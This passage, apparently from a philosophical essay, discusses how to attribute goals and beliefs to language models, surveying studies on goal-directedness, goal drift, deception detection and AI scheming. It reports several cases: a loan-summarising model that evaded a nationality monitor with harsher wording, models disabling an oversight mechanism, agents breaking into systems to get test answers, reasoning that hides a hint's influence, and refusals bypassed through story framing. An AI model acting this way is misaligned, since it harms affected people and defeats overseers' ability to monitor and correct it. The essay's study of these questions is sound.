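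We can tell some of the mouse's possible goals apart by putting bread in the maze. If no test could separate two goals, there may be no fact about which one the mouse has, just as a thermostat's states are hardly about temperature. But once someone has specified the cheese and the two turnings, whether the goal saves 0.53 bits is a matter of fact. It would be a mistake to report that the mouse has a goal-directedness of 0.53 without adding that the score is for cheese.

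Examining a system's internals is not an easy alternative to inferring its goals from its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They acknowledge that a different program might have succeeded, but the result is what an interpretivist would expect if systems can share a pattern without sharing a code, as with the two sisters who both know about Paris.

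### The case for attitudes

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into two: whether they have internal representations, and whether they have dispositions to act. They survey several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. On structural theories, for example, inner states represent things if they are related to one another as the things are, like dots on a map. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found inside it a record of the board that affected which moves it predicted (cited in Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*).

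Such a record is evidence that the model does not work like Block's lookup table, because the model uses the same information to predict many different moves. It does not show that the model wants to win. Li and colleagues trained it to predict moves, and a commentator can predict moves without caring who wins.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks we should judge whether an AI system is an intentional agent by whether treating it as one explains it well. He expects many people to find Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter, but he keeps Dennett's emphasis on explanation. Being a computer does not disqualify a system, because people are also made of parts without minds, their cells. List sets out conditions for agency and free will but does not try to settle whether any current system meets them.

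Others compare a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this comparison up to a point. Even a new sentence from a model may take its meaning from human sentences it learned from. They think new reference is harder for the comparison to explain. Suppose a woman describes an unnamed beetle from her garden, a model suggests calling it "Marlow's lantern", and the two go on using the name. No earlier text used that name for that beetle. We could say that the model intended to name the beetle, or that the woman gave the name its meaning by accepting it. The second explanation becomes harder to defend if the model passes the name to another program and nobody reads the exchange.

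Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's outputs have no literal meanings, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. An interpretivist will dispute the claim about intentions, because on her view whether a model has them depends on whether attributing them makes the model easier to predict.

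Schwitzgebel's dispositional account gives a more divided answer. A model may say that Paris is the capital of France and reason from it as a believer would, but feel no surprise if a map shows otherwise. That would resemble his in-between cases, which he settles by choosing the most useful description, and people will probably do the same with robots. If a household robot keeps looking for the cups in the wrong cupboard, its owner will say that it thinks they are there, and she will know how to correct it. After a few years she may no longer hear "thinks" as a metaphor. Schwitzgebel's example of aliens who hate plaid dungarees suggests that this use of the word would be reasonable, since he wants one word for what different kinds of minds have in common.

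### How hard a model tries

Even if a language model has goals, it may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't pursue the goal very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

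In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could by choosing two blocks from a set of three to five, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different answers each time. The researchers estimated what the model could do by giving it each part of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block. If random choice gives towers averaging 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 18 by measuring as carefully as it can but reaches 17, its score is two thirds. It gained two of the three centimetres available over random choice.

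Researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. When a task involved measuring blocks, every model measured each block fewer times if measuring was part of a larger task than if it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though two came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

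These models are now old, so we can learn little about current ones from their scores. The more lasting result is their ranking, which was roughly the same on all four main tasks. This suggests that the tests measured something about the models and not just about blocks, but it isn't clear what. The researchers mention that companies may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measured once may therefore have been careless about the tower, or it may have been diligently pursuing speed. The student's tutor and sister disagreed over the same choice, between explaining behavior by a goal and explaining it by how a goal is pursued.

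Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, could find its way across a grid one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

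If a model collects a key it doesn't need, we could interpret this as a desire for keys, a false belief that the key will be needed, or a habit learned from games and stories in which keys matter. We can test these interpretations. Telling the model that there is no door should remove a false belief but not a desire. If we replace the key with a coin and the model collects that too, the behavior isn't specific to keys.

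Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such a map could help distinguish mistakes from unusual goals. If the model goes left when the goal is on the right, but its map puts the goal on the left, it is probably mistaken about the goal's location rather than pursuing something else. This inference is only as reliable as the map, and these maps were coarse.

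### How long a goal lasts

A goal that lasts only a few steps would hardly help anyone predict an agent that works for hours. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), but all the agents drifted to some degree. The drift increased along with their tendency to imitate patterns in what they had already processed, so a model may repeat an action simply because it has done it many times before.

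Other researchers look for preferences that nobody has given a model. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time and fitted a single utility scale to the answers. They reported that the scale fitted larger models' choices better. Interpretivists look for this kind of pattern, in which a few numbers predict many choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in effect replied with *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which found that models' stated preferences varied a good deal with the format of the question.

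Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also gave conflicting answers when the format changed, so sensitivity to framing does not show that a model has no preferences. But it matters more for models, because their answers are nearly all the evidence we have, whereas the students' behavior outside the experiment also showed that they wanted to win money. To find out whether a model prefers one outcome to another, we would have to give it work in which it could bring about either and see whether the scale predicts what it does. Averaging over formats cannot replace this test. For example, averaging over both orders wrongly makes a model that always picks the first option look perfectly indifferent.

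*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, recommends going further and intervening. It proposes tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise one. Mrs Gardner's husband would pass such a test, because when one road is closed he takes another and still arrives with the wine.

### Prompts and roles

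A model's apparent beliefs can also depend on the text it has just received. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which concerns detectors meant to reveal when an AI system is deliberately deceiving someone. To test such a detector, researchers need clear examples of deception, and to label an example they need to know what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues think that finding this out is difficult at best and that for current models there may be no determinate answer.

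A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. We can test the dog by seeing whether it changes its approach when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it doesn't, it is probably not thinking about what its owner believes.

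Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. The applicants are harmed either way, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting what the model would do if someone changed the monitor.

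Role-play causes a second difficulty. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation that encourages deception. The model may then be following an instruction to play a liar, much as an actor playing Iago tells lies on stage without deceiving anyone.

Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a museum is open on Mondays, and in another, after reading a notice that says otherwise, that the museum is closed. The model may have been honest both times, if it accepted the notice, even though someone comparing the answers might think it lied in one of them. People also change their minds when they read notices, but a person keeps the new belief afterward, while a model may begin its next conversation as though it had never seen the notice.

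### Washoe and Nim

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs in the first few years and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to interpret for apes in the wild, but he recorded Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which was sixteen signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

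Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar faults in studies of scheming, which relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and did not clearly define what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs because "Nothing else matters", and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. These models may have been scheming, or they may have been following the first instruction. The obvious control is to repeat the experiment without that instruction.

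The comparison seems fair for that experiment, but AI researchers have an advantage Terrace lacked. They can give a model the same conversation a thousand times with only one sentence changed. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Incident investigators may also have to attribute a motive. Suppose some agents break into another company's systems during a test, and the investigators suspect the agents wanted either to steal the answers or to find out how the scoring worked. An agent that wanted the answers would look for different files from one that wanted to understand the scoring, so the investigators can check both explanations against the record of what the agents did.

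### What has the goal

When a person wants something, it is usually obvious who wants it, but it can be unclear what has the goal when an AI system seems to pursue one. Suppose a shop's chatbot, Ruby, steers one customer after another towards the most expensive kettle. The goal might belong to the underlying language model, the character Ruby, each separate conversation, or a larger arrangement that includes Ruby. Peacocke's remote-controlled body raised a similar question, which was answered by finding out what controlled the body's movements.

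The shop can find out whether the goal belongs to Ruby or to the model by changing one and keeping the other. If another company's model also pushes the expensive kettle when given Ruby's instructions, the goal belongs to the character. If the original model recommends the cheapest kettle when it plays somebody else, the goal was not the model's. But if every character the model plays, including a poet and a chemistry tutor, finds some reason to mention expensive kettles, we should describe the model itself as wanting to sell them.

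A description of an AI system may be partly about the model and partly about the conversation. In Everitt and colleagues' tests, the goal of building a tall tower came from the instructions and would have disappeared without them, but how hard a model tried stayed fairly constant across tasks. So it is reasonable to attribute the goal to the conversation and the diligence to the model.

Goals are hardest to attribute when a language model plays a character. We know that the actor playing Iago means no harm because we can talk to him offstage. Most language models have a default character, a helpful assistant, which companies train them to play. The assistant may show us the model's own goals, or it may be another role. If the assistant's habits persist when the model plays other characters, for instance if a villain also refuses to explain how to make a bomb, we have some reason to attribute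 those habits to the model. If nothing carries over, the model may have no goals of its own apart from those of its characters. The villain can still do harm in that case, because a model that plays one with access to someone's email account will send real emails.

Goals can also belong to a group. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises when agents interact, instead of looking for goals inside each one. Suppose one program writes advertisements, a second keeps the ones that sell best, and the first learns from those. Together they may produce more and more misleading advertisements, and adjust when a regulator bans one kind, though neither does this when run alone. The pair would be pursuing sales by misleading people, much as Guala's hiring committee had circular preferences that none of its members had.

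### What carries over from people

Dennett's basic method applies to AI systems with little change, since it does not require a system to be alive or to resemble a brain. Whether anyone owes an AI system something because it has goals is a separate question, as it was for the thermostat.

Dennett's rules for finding goals carry over less well to language models. With people, an interpreter can start from his list of familiar desires, such as food and comfort, but that list is no starting point for a language model. A model may write movingly about hunger because it learned from text by people who had felt it, but it doesn't eat. Its training rewarded other things, such as answers that people approved of. An interpreter can guess at its goals from those rewards, but the key in Arghal and colleagues' study shows that a model may also be drawn to things that nobody meant to reward.

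An interpreter also can't assume that what she learns about an AI system in one situation will hold in the next. If a friend refuses mushrooms at lunch, we expect him to refuse them at dinner, and our experience with people supports the expectation. A model that refuses a request may grant it when the user presents it as part of a story. We can still find stable patterns in what the model does, but we have to test how far each one extends.

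First-person authority carries over least to AI systems. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to that answer, but the reasoning they wrote out mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were no better at explaining why they preferred the stockings on the right. But people can also commit themselves to a goal by stating it, as the woman does when she tells her friends that she wants to learn French. If a model says that it wants to help someone learn French but keeps no record of saying so, the statement won't affect how it treats her the next time she asks, so she should judge what it wants by how it teaches.
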